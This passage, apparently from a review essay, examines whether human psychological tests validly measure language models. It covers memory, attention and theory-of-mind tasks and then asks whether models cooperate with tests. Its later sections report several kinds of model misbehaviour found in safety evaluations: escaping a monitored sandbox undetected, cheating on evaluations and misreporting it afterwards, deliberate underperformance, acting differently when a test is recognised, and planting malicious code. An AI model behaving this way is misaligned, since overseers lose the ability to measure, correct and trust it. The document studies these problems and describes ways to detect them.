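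If a model has a stable profile, it should answer a given questionnaire in much the same way each time. Having a personality trait requires more than this consistency. *Personality testing of large language models* quotes a definition of personality as a "relatively stable, consistent, and enduring internal characteristic" that people infer from someone's behaviour, feelings, habits and attitudes. If a model were agreeable in this sense, the same characteristic would affect both its answers to forward and reverse items and how it treats a rude user. In *LLMs Aren't Human*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) compared models' responses to personality tests with six defining characteristics of personality and concluded that the models fully meet none of them. Shao and colleagues accept the distinction between a stable profile and a trait, and do not claim to have found human-like personalities.

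Meyer and colleagues warn against concluding from these results that models have no lasting tendencies of their own, since human questionnaires may be the wrong way to look for them. In the study by Contreras, people who read the models' replies could tell, with fair reliability, that some models were more guarded than others, although this difference was missing from the models' descriptions of themselves.

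## Do models perform attention, memory and social reasoning tasks as people do?

Psychologists study memory and attention mainly with short laboratory tasks. In digit span, a person receives a series of digits and repeats them in order or backwards. In n-back, letters appear one at a time and the person says whether each one matches the letter n steps earlier. In a 2-back task with the letters G, V, G, the third letter is a match. These tasks record what people do, so they don't depend on people describing themselves accurately, as questionnaires do. A language model can do the tasks too, once a researcher has turned them into text.

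### What a task loses when it becomes text

In a 2-back task, a person has to keep the last two letters in mind and drop the older one each time a new letter appears. People can forget the earlier letters, which are no longer on the screen, and they have little time before the next one appears. A model usually has all the earlier letters in its input, so it has to find the one two places back, which is more like checking a list than remembering it. The model also has no deadline, and it writes a word where a person would press a key.

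Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, adapted 13 psychological tasks for language models. Five of them illustrate how much the adaptation can change:

| Task | What a person does | What changes in text |
|---|---|---|
| Digit span | Repeats digits from memory | The digits stay visible, with no time pressure |
| N-back | Presses a key to report whether letters match | Earlier letters and answers stay visible |
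| Stroop | Names the ink colour of a word, such as "red" printed in blue | A written colour label replaces the ink, and there is no reaction time |
| Go/no-go | Presses a key for one colour and holds back for others | The model writes PRESS or WITHHOLD |
| Word-list learning | Recalls 16 words over five rounds, then again after a delay | The list stays visible, and a label replaces the delay |

The Stroop task is hard for people because reading is so automatic that the word interferes with naming the ink colour. In the text version, the colour is also given as a written word. The model still has to report one label and ignore another, but the task no longer sets a fast habit against a slower skill. Similarly, a person in the go/no-go task has to stop a movement, whereas a model writes "WITHHOLD" as it would write any other answer.

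These changes can make a familiar measure meaningless. In the word-list task, psychologists use the gain in words recalled per round as a measure of learning. People recalled 7.2 of the 16 words in the first round and gained about 1.5 words per round. The models recalled 13.5 words in the first round and did slightly worse after that. The list was in their input the whole time, so they had little to learn, and the lack of gain does not show that they could not learn.

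The same change can make models score far above people. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In one task, people saw digits one at a time and could repeat 6.88 on average. All nine models repeated series of up to 20 digits without a mistake. Because the digits stayed in the models' input, this is good evidence of accurate copying but not of a good memory.

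### Fifty-four models on thirteen tasks

Hou and colleagues tested 54 open-weight models from 23 families, with 0.36 billion to 141 billion parameters. They compared the models' results on each task with human data from the study the task came from.

| Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 2-back: said "match" to an ordinary non-matching letter | 7.1% | 32.8% |
| Stroop: correct when word and colour agree | 97.6% | 92.6% |
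| Stroop: correct when word and colour conflict | 92.5% | 55.5% |
| Digit span: nine digits forwards | 32.7% | 75.0% |
| Digit span: three digits backwards | 96.1% | 61.1% |

On the digit-span test, models did better than people on the series that people find very hard, and worse on one that nearly everybody gets right. People average 64% across these two conditions and models average 68%, so a researcher who reported only the averages would think the two groups were about equally good.

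In n-back, some letters are lures, which match a letter at the wrong distance, such as three steps back in a 2-back task. People and models both made the typical human mistake of saying "match" to lures more often than to other wrong letters. But the models also said "match" to about a third of the ordinary wrong letters, and they said it to real matches only 5 percentage points more often than to lures, compared with 37 points for people.

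When the word and colour conflicted in the Stroop task, models answered with the word 38% of the time, compared with 4% for people. This difference was much smaller among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, but they still gave far more false alarms than people in the n-back task. Larger models did not consistently perform more like people across the 13 tasks.

Psychologists sort these tasks into groups such as working memory (holding and using information for a short time), cognitive control and social reasoning. If the groups also applied to models, a model's scores on some working-memory tasks should help predict its score on another. Hou and colleagues predicted each score from a general factor in the other 12 tasks, using only models from other families. Adding the model's average on the remaining tasks in the same group reduced the prediction error by 3%, too little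 to rule out chance. Of the 600,600 ways to sort the tasks into groups of the same sizes, 14.6% did at least as well as the psychologists' groups.

A weak test could also produce this result, so Hou and colleagues tried the method on simulated data with groups about as distinct as those in a human sample. In 97 of 100 simulations, no more than 5% of the random groupings did as well as the true one, so the method could usually detect groups that distinct. However, when they compared people and models directly on the five tasks that all 345 people had taken, the difference in grouping was not statistically reliable. The results are a reason not to conclude from one task that a model has "good working memory", but they don't establish that its abilities are organised differently from ours.

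No people took the text versions, so some of the differences may come from adapting the tests to text. Hou and colleagues also did not test the leading closed-weight models, and other studies suggest that these models would avoid many of the failures. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were close to perfect on all ten tasks that Wang and colleagues used, including n-back. *CheeseBench* (2026), which turns experiments on rodents into text, includes a maze that tests working memory. The best open model solved it in 10% of attempts, while Claude Opus 4.7 solved it every time.

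Closed models do not always score highest. On the *CheeseBench* version of a task in which an animal learns to avoid something unpleasant, an open model scored 95%, while most closed models scored 10% to 40%. On a spatial memory test in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, GPT-5 scored about 0.99 out of 1 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored between 0.2 and 0.3.

Wang and colleagues also found near-perfect scores for open models with only 8 billion parameters, which is hard to reconcile with the n-back results in *CogBattery*. The two studies used different prompts, answer formats and scoring, and at least one of these differences probably explains the gap. A model's n-back score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing exactly which version of the task the model took.

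### How the form of a question can hide an ability

Young children often understand a word before they can say it, so a test that asks them to speak will underestimate their vocabulary. Speaking is a task demand, something the test requires but is not meant to measure. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) asked whether such demands affect weak models more than strong ones, just as they affect younger children more than older ones.

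The study used 13 open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and tested each ability in two ways. For grammar, the more demanding test showed a model two sentences, such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs", and asked which was more correct. The less demanding test checked which sentence the model assigned a higher probability. For reasoning problems, models either had to write the answer or only had to assign the right answer a higher probability than the alternatives. One problem asked for the price of a coat if a chair and the coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The answer is $1.50, though many people first think of $3.

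Hu and Frank called the difference between the two results the demand gap. For abilities scored as right or wrong, they calculated it as

$$\text{gap} = \ln\frac{p_{\text{low}}}{1 - p_{\text{low}}} - \ln\frac{p_{\text{high}}}{1 - p_{\text{high}}}$$

where $p_{\text{low}}$ is accuracy on the less demanding version and $p_{\text{high}}$ is accuracy on the more demanding one. If a small model gets 80% and 50%, its gap is 1.39. If a large model gets 95% and 90%, its gap is 0.75.

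The gap was reliably smaller in larger models for three of the four abilities: grammar, predicting the last word of a passage, and completing patterns of digits. Hu and Frank also tested ten versions of one model saved at different stages of training, and the less demanding tests revealed its abilities earlier. A researcher who used only the more demanding tests might conclude that an ability appears suddenly at a certain size, even though smaller models already had some of it.

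Guessing may explain part of the gap on the reasoning problems, because a model that guesses will sometimes choose the right option but almost never write the right answer. The grammar results are more convincing, since guessing is right half the time in both versions.

In a similar case from the *CogBattery* experiments, models answered two-option questions and stated how confident they were. Hou and colleagues calculated how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.71 and the models 0.57. For the 41 models where the researchers could compare the probabilities assigned to the two options, those probabilities scored 0.76. The models' stated confidence left out most of the useful information their calculations contained about which answers were right.

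In another task, models bet on their answers, and 37 of the 54 always made the same bet. Gemma 3 27B was right 87% of the time but always bet low. In a rerun, Hou and colleagues labelled the bets A and B and swapped the labels. Thirty of 51 models chose the same letter at least 90% of the time, whichever bet it stood for. Their bets mostly reflected a response bias, so they can't be used to judge whether the models knew when they were right.

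### Forgetting the letters or misunderstanding the task?

In an earlier study, Gong and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 did well at 1-back and much worse at 2-back and 3-back. They concluded that its working memory capacity was about three items, similar to people's. Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, suspected that weak models were doing the wrong task.

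Eight models received the same 50 sequences of 24 letters. Each test began with a complete worked example. After each letter, the model had to name both that letter and the one n steps back. These answers reveal more than "match" or "no match" would, because a wrong letter can show which rule the model followed.

| Model | Correct letter, 1-back | 2-back | 3-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 100% | 9% | 8% |
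| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 51% | 43% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 57% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 99% | 93% |

When told to do 2-back, Qwen named the letter one step back almost every time. If a person did this, the experimenter would explain the instructions again. Hu and Lewis tried that, with short practice sequences and corrections after each mistake, but in ten attempts Qwen never got two in a row right. Gemma started with the correct rule and drifted towards 1-back about halfway through. The model's own answers stay in its input, and when the researchers inserted more 1-back answers there, it became more likely to continue with 1-back.

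Llama 3.1 70B also did tasks of up to 10-back. At 10-back, its "identical" or "different" judgements were 72% correct, but answering "different" every time would have scored 67%, because only eight of the 24 letters were matches. The better evidence is that it named the exact letter ten steps back 57% of the time, or 72% after worked examples that built up from 1-back, and few people could do this.

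Scores also rose when the models had to list all the recent letters before answering. People don't have time to recite the letters, so Hu and Lewis regard this version as a different task.

These results undermine the claim that GPT-3.5 has a human-like memory limit, but they don't fully explain away its failure. Psychologists consider keeping to a rule over many steps part of cognitive control, and Gemma had trouble with it. GPT-3.5 also tended to start correctly and then drift, so its low average may reflect poor control more than limited memory capacity.

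Experimenters train people on such tasks first, so people rarely misunderstand them. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a comparison in which people matched verbs to subjects better than models did in sentences with several nested clauses. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, but the models had received none. When Andrew Lampinen gave the models a few examples, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than those the people had read.

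It is not always clear whether a task is fair. Some models could solve letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?", but did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Critics saw this as evidence that the models could not reason by analogy. Defenders replied that a shuffled alphabet requires counting positions, which those models did badly. Millière and Rathkopf point out that people have to count too but can look back at the alphabet, so the same demand may hinder a model more.

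### The false-belief story

Psychologists often test theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to people, by telling children a false-belief story. In the best-known one, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. Anne moves it to a box, and Sally comes back. Children who say Sally will look in the basket understand that she can believe something false.

In 2023, Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 solved theory-of-mind tasks about as well as nine-year-olds, and suggested that theory of mind might have emerged spontaneously in language models. To rule out memorisation, Kosinski later used 40 new tasks, written by an assistant who did not know the hypothesis. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), the newer GPT-4 solved about as many of these as six-year-olds do. Such comparisons appear to depend heavily on the test, because the stronger model matched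 younger children.

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made small changes to two of Kosinski's stories. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and cannot see inside. GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability to the correct answer, that Sam believes the bag contains chocolate. Each of these changes should have made "popcorn" the better answer, or at least removed the reason to say "chocolate":

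| Change to the story | Probability given to "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam what is inside, and Sam believes it | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label | 87% |

The answers also depended on irrelevant details. When the transparent-bag story ended with what Sam "loves eating", GPT-3.5 favoured popcorn, but an extra space between two sentences changed its answer to chocolate.

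Ullman argued that a few failures like these should outweigh many successes. If a machine gets 100 easy multiplications right but fails completely on 213 × 261, we should conclude that it has not learned to multiply, even though its average is above 99%.

### Replies to the small changes

When other researchers applied the transparent-container change more widely, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each got only 18.8% of the questions right. This weakens the objection that Ullman's examples came from only two of Kosinski's 40 tasks.

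Tests on people provide a stronger reply. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, gave changed stories of this kind to 757 people, who failed on half of the changes. If such failures prove that a model has no theory of mind, they should prove the same about people. People may fail because they read carelessly or expect the usual story, and a model might fail for a comparable reason.

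Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, looked for the step at which models go wrong. They took stories about transparent containers and added one piece of information at a time. GPT-4 was right 20% of the time on the original version. Adding that anyone could see inside made no difference, but adding that the character looked at the container raised accuracy to 40%, and adding that she "recognizes what is inside" raised it to 90%. In a control story of the same length, she recognised what the label said instead, and accuracy was only 27%.

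Pi and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 often failed to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container will recognise its contents. This failure shows a lack of common sense about seeing, not necessarily an inability to reason about beliefs. GPT-4 succeeded when told that the character recognises the contents, but this comes close to stating what she believes, so it leaves less for the model to infer. Given the same information, GPT-3.5 got only 54% right, barely better than guessing between two options.

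### Right and wrong answers for unexpected reasons

Strachan and colleagues gave five kinds of theory-of-mind test to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 70B and 250 people. All three models were nearly perfect on standard false-belief stories, including newly written ones. GPT-4 matched or beat people on every test except the faux pas test, in which a character says something hurtful without realising it. Llama 2, generally the weakest model, beat people only on the faux pas test.

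In one faux pas story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa calls them horrible. The test question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no. The GPT models usually answered that the story did not give this information, which is true. When Strachan and colleagues asked instead whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or did not know, GPT-4 answered correctly every time, so it had apparently made the inference but not given it as a definite answer to the first question.

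A model can get full marks on the original test by always answering that the speaker did not know, which is a simpler explanation for Llama 2's high score. The researchers rewrote several stories so that some versions implied the speaker did know and others gave no hint either way. People and GPT-4 changed their answers to fit, while Llama 2 answered these two kinds of version much the same way, so the original test had ranked the models in the wrong order.

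### Where newer models stand

de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested Claude, GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini, which can write out their reasoning before answering. Ullman's stories had been public for years, so the researchers wrote new ones on the same principles. The models nearly always gave correct answers about characters who could not read or had heard the truth from a friend. They also did well when a container with the wrong label was transparent, with full marks for all but Grok-3-mini. But when someone moved an object from one transparent container to another while its owner was away, only GPT-5 earned any marks, and it got half. When an object was moved from *on* one piece of furniture to *on* another, where the returning character could see it, every model scored zero.

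In one of these stories, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is out. In its reasoning, Claude followed the events correctly, described the story as a classic false-belief task and wrongly concluded that Adu would look on the chest. de Haan and colleagues think the difference from the classic task is obvious only to someone who pictures the scene. Claude may also have recognised the familiar puzzle and stopped looking for differences. The researchers did not give these stories to people, so it is unclear how many would make the same mistake.

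*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) uses a more active test, in which a model must plan and act so that someone comes to hold a particular belief. On its false-belief tasks, GPT-5 scored 32 percentage points above Claude Sonnet 4.5 and more than 40 above Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These large gaps make it unwise to generalise about what language models can do. All four models date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

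Ullman expected later models to pass false-belief tests and argued in advance that passing would not settle whether they can reason about beliefs. When we judge whether someone understands us, we consider how they produced their words as well as what they said. For example, a recording that plays "have a nice day" when triggered by a door sensor does not express a wish. On this view, a false-belief story can be a valid test for children, whose minds we have reason to think work like ours, without being valid for a machine.

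Strachan and colleagues add a reason to think the story is a different task for a model. People can easily remember where Sally left the marble, but they find it hard to set aside their own knowledge of where it is now. A model may have no perspective of its own to set aside, which would remove the story's main difficulty, much as keeping the digits in view removes the main difficulty of a digit span test.

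### What shared mistakes can reveal

Suppose two pupils each get six subtractions out of ten right. One makes scattered slips, while the other always takes the smaller digit from the larger, writing 52 − 38 = 26. Their scores don't show that the second pupil is using a wrong method. If a third pupil made the second one's mistakes on the same problems, we would have some reason to think that both used that method.

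The curse of knowledge is the tendency to let our own knowledge affect our judgement of what others believe. An experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested models for this bias with a false-belief story about an object in one of several containers. People who know which container holds the object tend to give it some weight when predicting where the character will look. GPT-5 gave it none, assigning about 100% to the place where the character had left the object. GPT-4o showed the opposite of the human bias under some conditions. GPT-5's answers were better than people's, which makes it less likely that it reached them in the way people do.

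Wang and colleagues tried to make models forget as people do. Telling a model to act like a person with limited memory mostly had little effect. Making it answer from notes with only four slots brought its digit-span scores much closer to human ones, but the mistakes still differed from people's. People who got one digit wrong also got the next one wrong 71% of the time. The figure was 94% for models working from notes, often because they stopped partway through the series, and 56% for models given only the instruction, because they tended to repeat the whole series with one or two digits changed.

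Wang and colleagues also gave GPT-5.4 examples of people's answers to copy. Its digit-span results became more human-like with examples from digit span, but not with examples from a word-recognition task, although people's limited working memory affects both tasks. GPT-5.4 seems to have learned what human digit-span answers look like without acquiring anything that worked as a general memory limit.

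A model can make the same mistakes as people without performing the task as they do, because models learn from text that people wrote. For example, it may give the usual wrong answer to a famous riddle because that answer appears in its training data. Shared mistakes on new problems are better evidence of a similar process, especially if people and models both stop making them after the same change to the task.

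Making different mistakes from people doesn't show that a model lacks an ability, since an unfamiliar method can still work. The pattern of mistakes matters when someone wants to use a model in place of people. Wang and colleagues asked models to predict which versions of a text readers would remember best. With ordinary prompts, leading models predicted that readers would answer every question correctly, so a teacher couldn't use the predictions to find out what students will forget.

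## Does the system being tested cooperate with the test?

Examiners usually assume that people do their best on a memory test, but a person claiming compensation for a head injury may receive more money if their memory seems worse than it is. Psychologists call it malingering when someone fakes or exaggerates symptoms to gain something. *Using the yes/no recognition response pattern to detect memory malingering* cites a study in which up to 44.6% of the claimants investigated had abnormal scores on tests of effort.

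### How examiners check effort and honesty

In the Test of Memory Malingering, a person looks at 50 line drawings of common objects. The examiner then shows each drawing next to a new one and asks which the person has seen before. They go through this procedure twice, and sometimes the examiner asks a further round of questions about 15 minutes later.

The test looks hard but is very easy. *Testing Claims of Crime-Related Amnesia* explains that patients with real brain disorders do quite well on it, while people faking poor memory often do much worse because they want to convince the examiner. A score below 45 in either the second round or the later one counts as a sign of faking.

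A score far below 25 supports a stronger conclusion. Someone who remembers nothing has an even chance on each question, so the probability of getting $k$ or fewer right by guessing is

$$P(X \le k) = \frac{1}{2^{50}} \sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{50}{j}$$

| Score | Probability of scoring this low or lower by guessing |
|---|---|
| 20 | 10% |
| 17 | 1.6% |
| 15 | 0.33% (about 1 in 300) |
| 10 | 0.0012% (about 1 in 84,000) |

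*Towards Solving the Riddle of Forgetting in Functional Amnesia* describes a patient, Mrs. X, who scored 26, 15 and 23 in the three rounds. If she had guessed throughout, the chance of at least one score of 15 or lower would have been about 1 in 100. To score reliably below 25, a person has to recognise many of the right drawings and choose the others. A very low score is therefore evidence that the person's memory works. Someone who misunderstood the task and kept choosing the new drawing would also score very low, so the examiner has to rule that out.

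When people fake a problem, many answer at random, which gives a score near 25. In *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders*, Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019) asked 73 people to fake red-green colour blindness and examined whether the pattern of their answers could reveal the faking. One method counts runs of the same answer, because people who try to look random often switch between options too regularly.

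People can also notice that a test is checking their effort. Omer and Braw (2021), in *The Multi-Level Pattern Memory Test (MPMT)*, designed a test to be harder to recognise as an effort test. It separated honest people from those told to fake, though somewhat less well than the Test of Memory Malingering.

Questionnaires need other checks. Some pair statements with nearly the same meaning, so that careless respondents contradict themselves. Others include statements such as "I have never been annoyed with anyone", which hardly anybody can truthfully agree with. A person who agrees with many of these is probably trying to make a good impression. The clinical inventory that researchers gave to models playing characters has validity scales of this general kind.

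### What cooperation means for a model

A model cooperates with a test if its answers depend on the trait being measured in the way the test requires. We can ask whether it cooperates in this sense without deciding whether it wants anything. An arithmetic test requires the model to give the best answers it can, while an honesty test requires it to behave as it would outside the test.

A system fails to cooperate most visibly when it refuses a question, but it can also evade monitoring. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests many leading models before release, includes an experiment in which models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, while another program monitored their actions. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings,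 reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped the weakest sandbox without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

Mythos 5.2's 45% success rate excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused to try. Out of 100 runs, it would attempt 36 and succeed in about 16. The 45% is the better estimate of its ability if the refused runs were no harder than the others. The 16% is closer to how often this version would attempt the task and succeed when told to do it.

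Refusals also complicate comparisons between generations of models. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models act as research assistants in a simulated AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. Two Claude models often refused the work. In later tests, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 refused much less often. A model that refuses a task has no opportunity to sabotage it, so the newer models were tested for sabotage on a larger share of the tasks.

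Sometimes researchers want to measure refusal itself. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that scores on HarmBench, which rewards models for refusing harmful requests, were negatively correlated with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards them for answering harmless ones. A model that refused everything would do very well on HarmBench and very badly on OR-Bench-Hard. Using both benchmarks has the same advantage as mixing forward- and reverse-scored items in a questionnaire.

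### Answers that come from training

A model that describes itself as honest may be repeating the sort of answer its developer rewarded in training. Similarly, a job applicant who has read a book on interviews may say that their greatest weakness is perfectionism, which shows that they prepared but not what their weaknesses are. Jung and colleagues found negative correlations between models' answers about prejudice and their behaviour, which is consistent with models repeating rewarded answers.

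Models' accounts of what they have just done are unreliable too. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that AISI put five leading models through 475 test runs each. All five cheated, for example by looking up answers online or probing the software that ran the test. When asked afterwards, the models named what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time, so asking a model whether it cheated is a weak check. AISI does not think the models were trying to deceive anyone, and the experiment doesn't show whether training produced the false answers.

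Training can also teach a model to behave in a particular way only when it is being graded. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment by Qi and colleagues at Anthropic, who deliberately trained a version of Claude on badly designed graded tasks. The model learned to cheat on such tasks but did no worse than the ordinary model on safety tests that did not involve hacking or grading. When a prompt said it would be graded and the grader was clearly visible, it did things it otherwise refused to do. A researcher who used only those safety tests would have missed the problem.

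### How often models recognise a test

In one AISI test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend, in 96% of cases. This is weaker than concluding that it was in one. A model that considered the possibility in every conversation would score 100% even if it could not tell a test from ordinary use.

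To rule this out, researchers need the corresponding figure for real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in a safety test with their behaviour in similar situations in real use. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models wrote that they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases. They were therefore responding to real differences between the test and real use, although they also mistook some real cases for tests. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports a similar weakness in nine earlier models, all of which guessed "test" too often in a study of 1,000 transcripts.

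These figures cover only suspicions that the models put into words, and Anthropic acknowledged that Claude Mythos 5 did not always voice them. For Mythos 5.2, its researchers therefore also used tools that examine a model's internal activity. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) explains that a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that signs of test recognition were connected to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

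Anthropic's 43% and AISI's 96% come from different tests and measure different things, since only Anthropic's figure requires the model's recognition of the test to be linked to a choice it made. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much recognition changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. If recognition made the model more cautious, it would look safer in the tests than it is.

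Test recognition makes some of Anthropic's encouraging results harder to interpret. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of more than 1,800 test scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The improvement may reflect better behaviour, better recognition of tests, or both. But recognition is probably not the whole explanation, because Claude Opus 5.5 did almost as well, at 3.3%, and showed fewer signs of recognising the tests.

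### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Researchers can separate the effect of knowing about a test from the effect of knowing what it measures by changing what they tell a model and keeping the task the same. Hsu and Arnesen did this when testing whether models respect warnings they come across while working. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured made a large one. The correct objective raised the success rate, and an incorrect one lowered it.

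The models' own guesses about the test's purpose followed the same pattern. Models that guessed correctly that it was about respecting warnings succeeded in 61.3% of runs. Those that guessed it was about resisting prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a document or web page to mislead a model, succeeded in only 22.8%. A model that thinks a warning is a planted instruction has a reason to ignore it.

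All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. This is the opposite of the usual worry, that models will behave well only while someone is watching. But the test cases and real cases were only roughly matched, so differences between them may explain part of the gap.

A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2, supports the usual worry that models behave differently when they know they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, then added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7% for Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for the older Fable 5.1. peralice calls the result very tentative, and it comes from a single artificial task. The added line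 also hinted at what the test measured, which may be why it had an effect when the plain announcement used by Hsu and Arnesen did not.

The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, removed the parts of a model's reasoning where it noted that it was being tested. The model then took more covert actions, which suggests that recognising the test had been restraining it.

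A model may also mention being tested without that causing its behaviour. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software used by real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model reasons that nothing is real.

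### Ability tests and tests of character

People taking an ability test are supposed to know that it is a test, because the examiner wants their best work. A student who knows calculus can deliberately score badly, but one who doesn't can't score well by pretending. Likewise, a model that recognises a mathematics test still has to solve the problems, so recognition alone does little to undermine a high score on an ability test.

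Cheating undermines the test's validity. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* points out that a model can appear to have an ability when it actually completed a difficult task by exploiting a flaw in the task or its environment. The examiner has to check how the model got the answer as well as whether it was right.

A test of character is meant to measure how someone usually behaves, not their best effort. A cautious person and a reckless one can both answer a questionnaire cautiously, without any special ability. If a model changes its behaviour because it detects such a test, the result can be wrong in either direction, as the experiments with OpenAI's models and Fable 5.2 suggest.

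Low scores on ability tests raise the problem of the injury claimant again, especially if the test is for a dangerous ability and a high score could lead a developer to restrict the model. *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (Kumari) reports Anthropic's warning that a model could deliberately score below its ability on such a test, on a person's instructions or by its own choice.

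### Which human checks work on models

On 50 two-choice questions, a person or model that guesses would get an average of 25 right. A score of 10 from a model would be strong evidence that it could tell the right answers from the wrong ones, though it might still have misread the instructions or confused the answer labels. A tendency to choose option A would not explain the score if A were correct half the time, because the model would then get about 25. Running the same 50 questions again would add little, since the model might repeat a misunderstanding.

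The cut-off of 45 does not apply to AI models. Like the MoCA's, it is based on results from human patients, and a model might do badly because it is poor at interpreting drawings.

Checks for contradictory answers are useful when testing models, but checks for self-flattering answers are harder to interpret. A person who claims never to have been annoyed is probably not being candid, but the same claim from a model might be true or have no clear meaning.

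Statistical audits of response patterns transfer better to AI systems. Suppose test takers at one level of ability have a 90%, 80%, 30% and 10% chance of answering four questions correctly. The probability of getting the two easy ones right and the two hard ones wrong is $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.9 \approx 0.45$. The probability of the reverse is $0.1 \times 0.2 \times 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.0006$. Both patterns give a score of two out of four, but the second is about 750 times less likely and should be investigated.

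Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried such audits on safety benchmarks, using runs in which they knew a model was underperforming. With the threshold set to flag 10% of genuine runs by mistake, the audit caught 90% to 97% of runs in which the model underperformed selectively. It worked less well when a model did worse across the board, because the answers then looked like those of an ordinary, weaker model. Comparing the model with its past results on 40 questions caught 84% of these runs, and comparing its individual answers with earlier ones raised this to at least 94%.

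A false-alarm rate of 10% is high if deliberate underperformance is rare. If it occurred in one run out of 100, and an audit caught 90% of cases, only about 8% of the audit's alarms would be correct. The underperforming models were all prompted to underperform, and models trained to do so may be harder to catch.

An odd pattern can also come from contamination, or from models and people finding different questions hard. Testers therefore have to take the expected pattern from other models, as this study did. Judged by human norms, the models that could repeat nine digits forwards but struggled with three backwards would have appeared to be faking.

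Omer and Braw disguised their test, and researchers can do the same with models. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* proposes removing identifying details from real conversations and letting the new model continue them. But OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that small inconsistencies in simulated replies from software tools can still give the test away, and that newer models are better at spotting them.

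Developers can also compare test results with records of real use, which clinicians can rarely do in such detail. OpenAI found that models that scored better on the warnings test tended to respect warnings more often in real use. The test was therefore useful for comparing models, even though it underestimated how often each one respected warnings in practice.

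## What would a valid inference from an AI system's score require?

Researchers who agree that human tests can give misleading results for language models disagree about what to do. Some want to drop the tests and write new ones for AI systems. Others would keep them under strict conditions, rate abilities on scales that need no norm sample, or use scores only to rank models against each other.

### Replacing human tests

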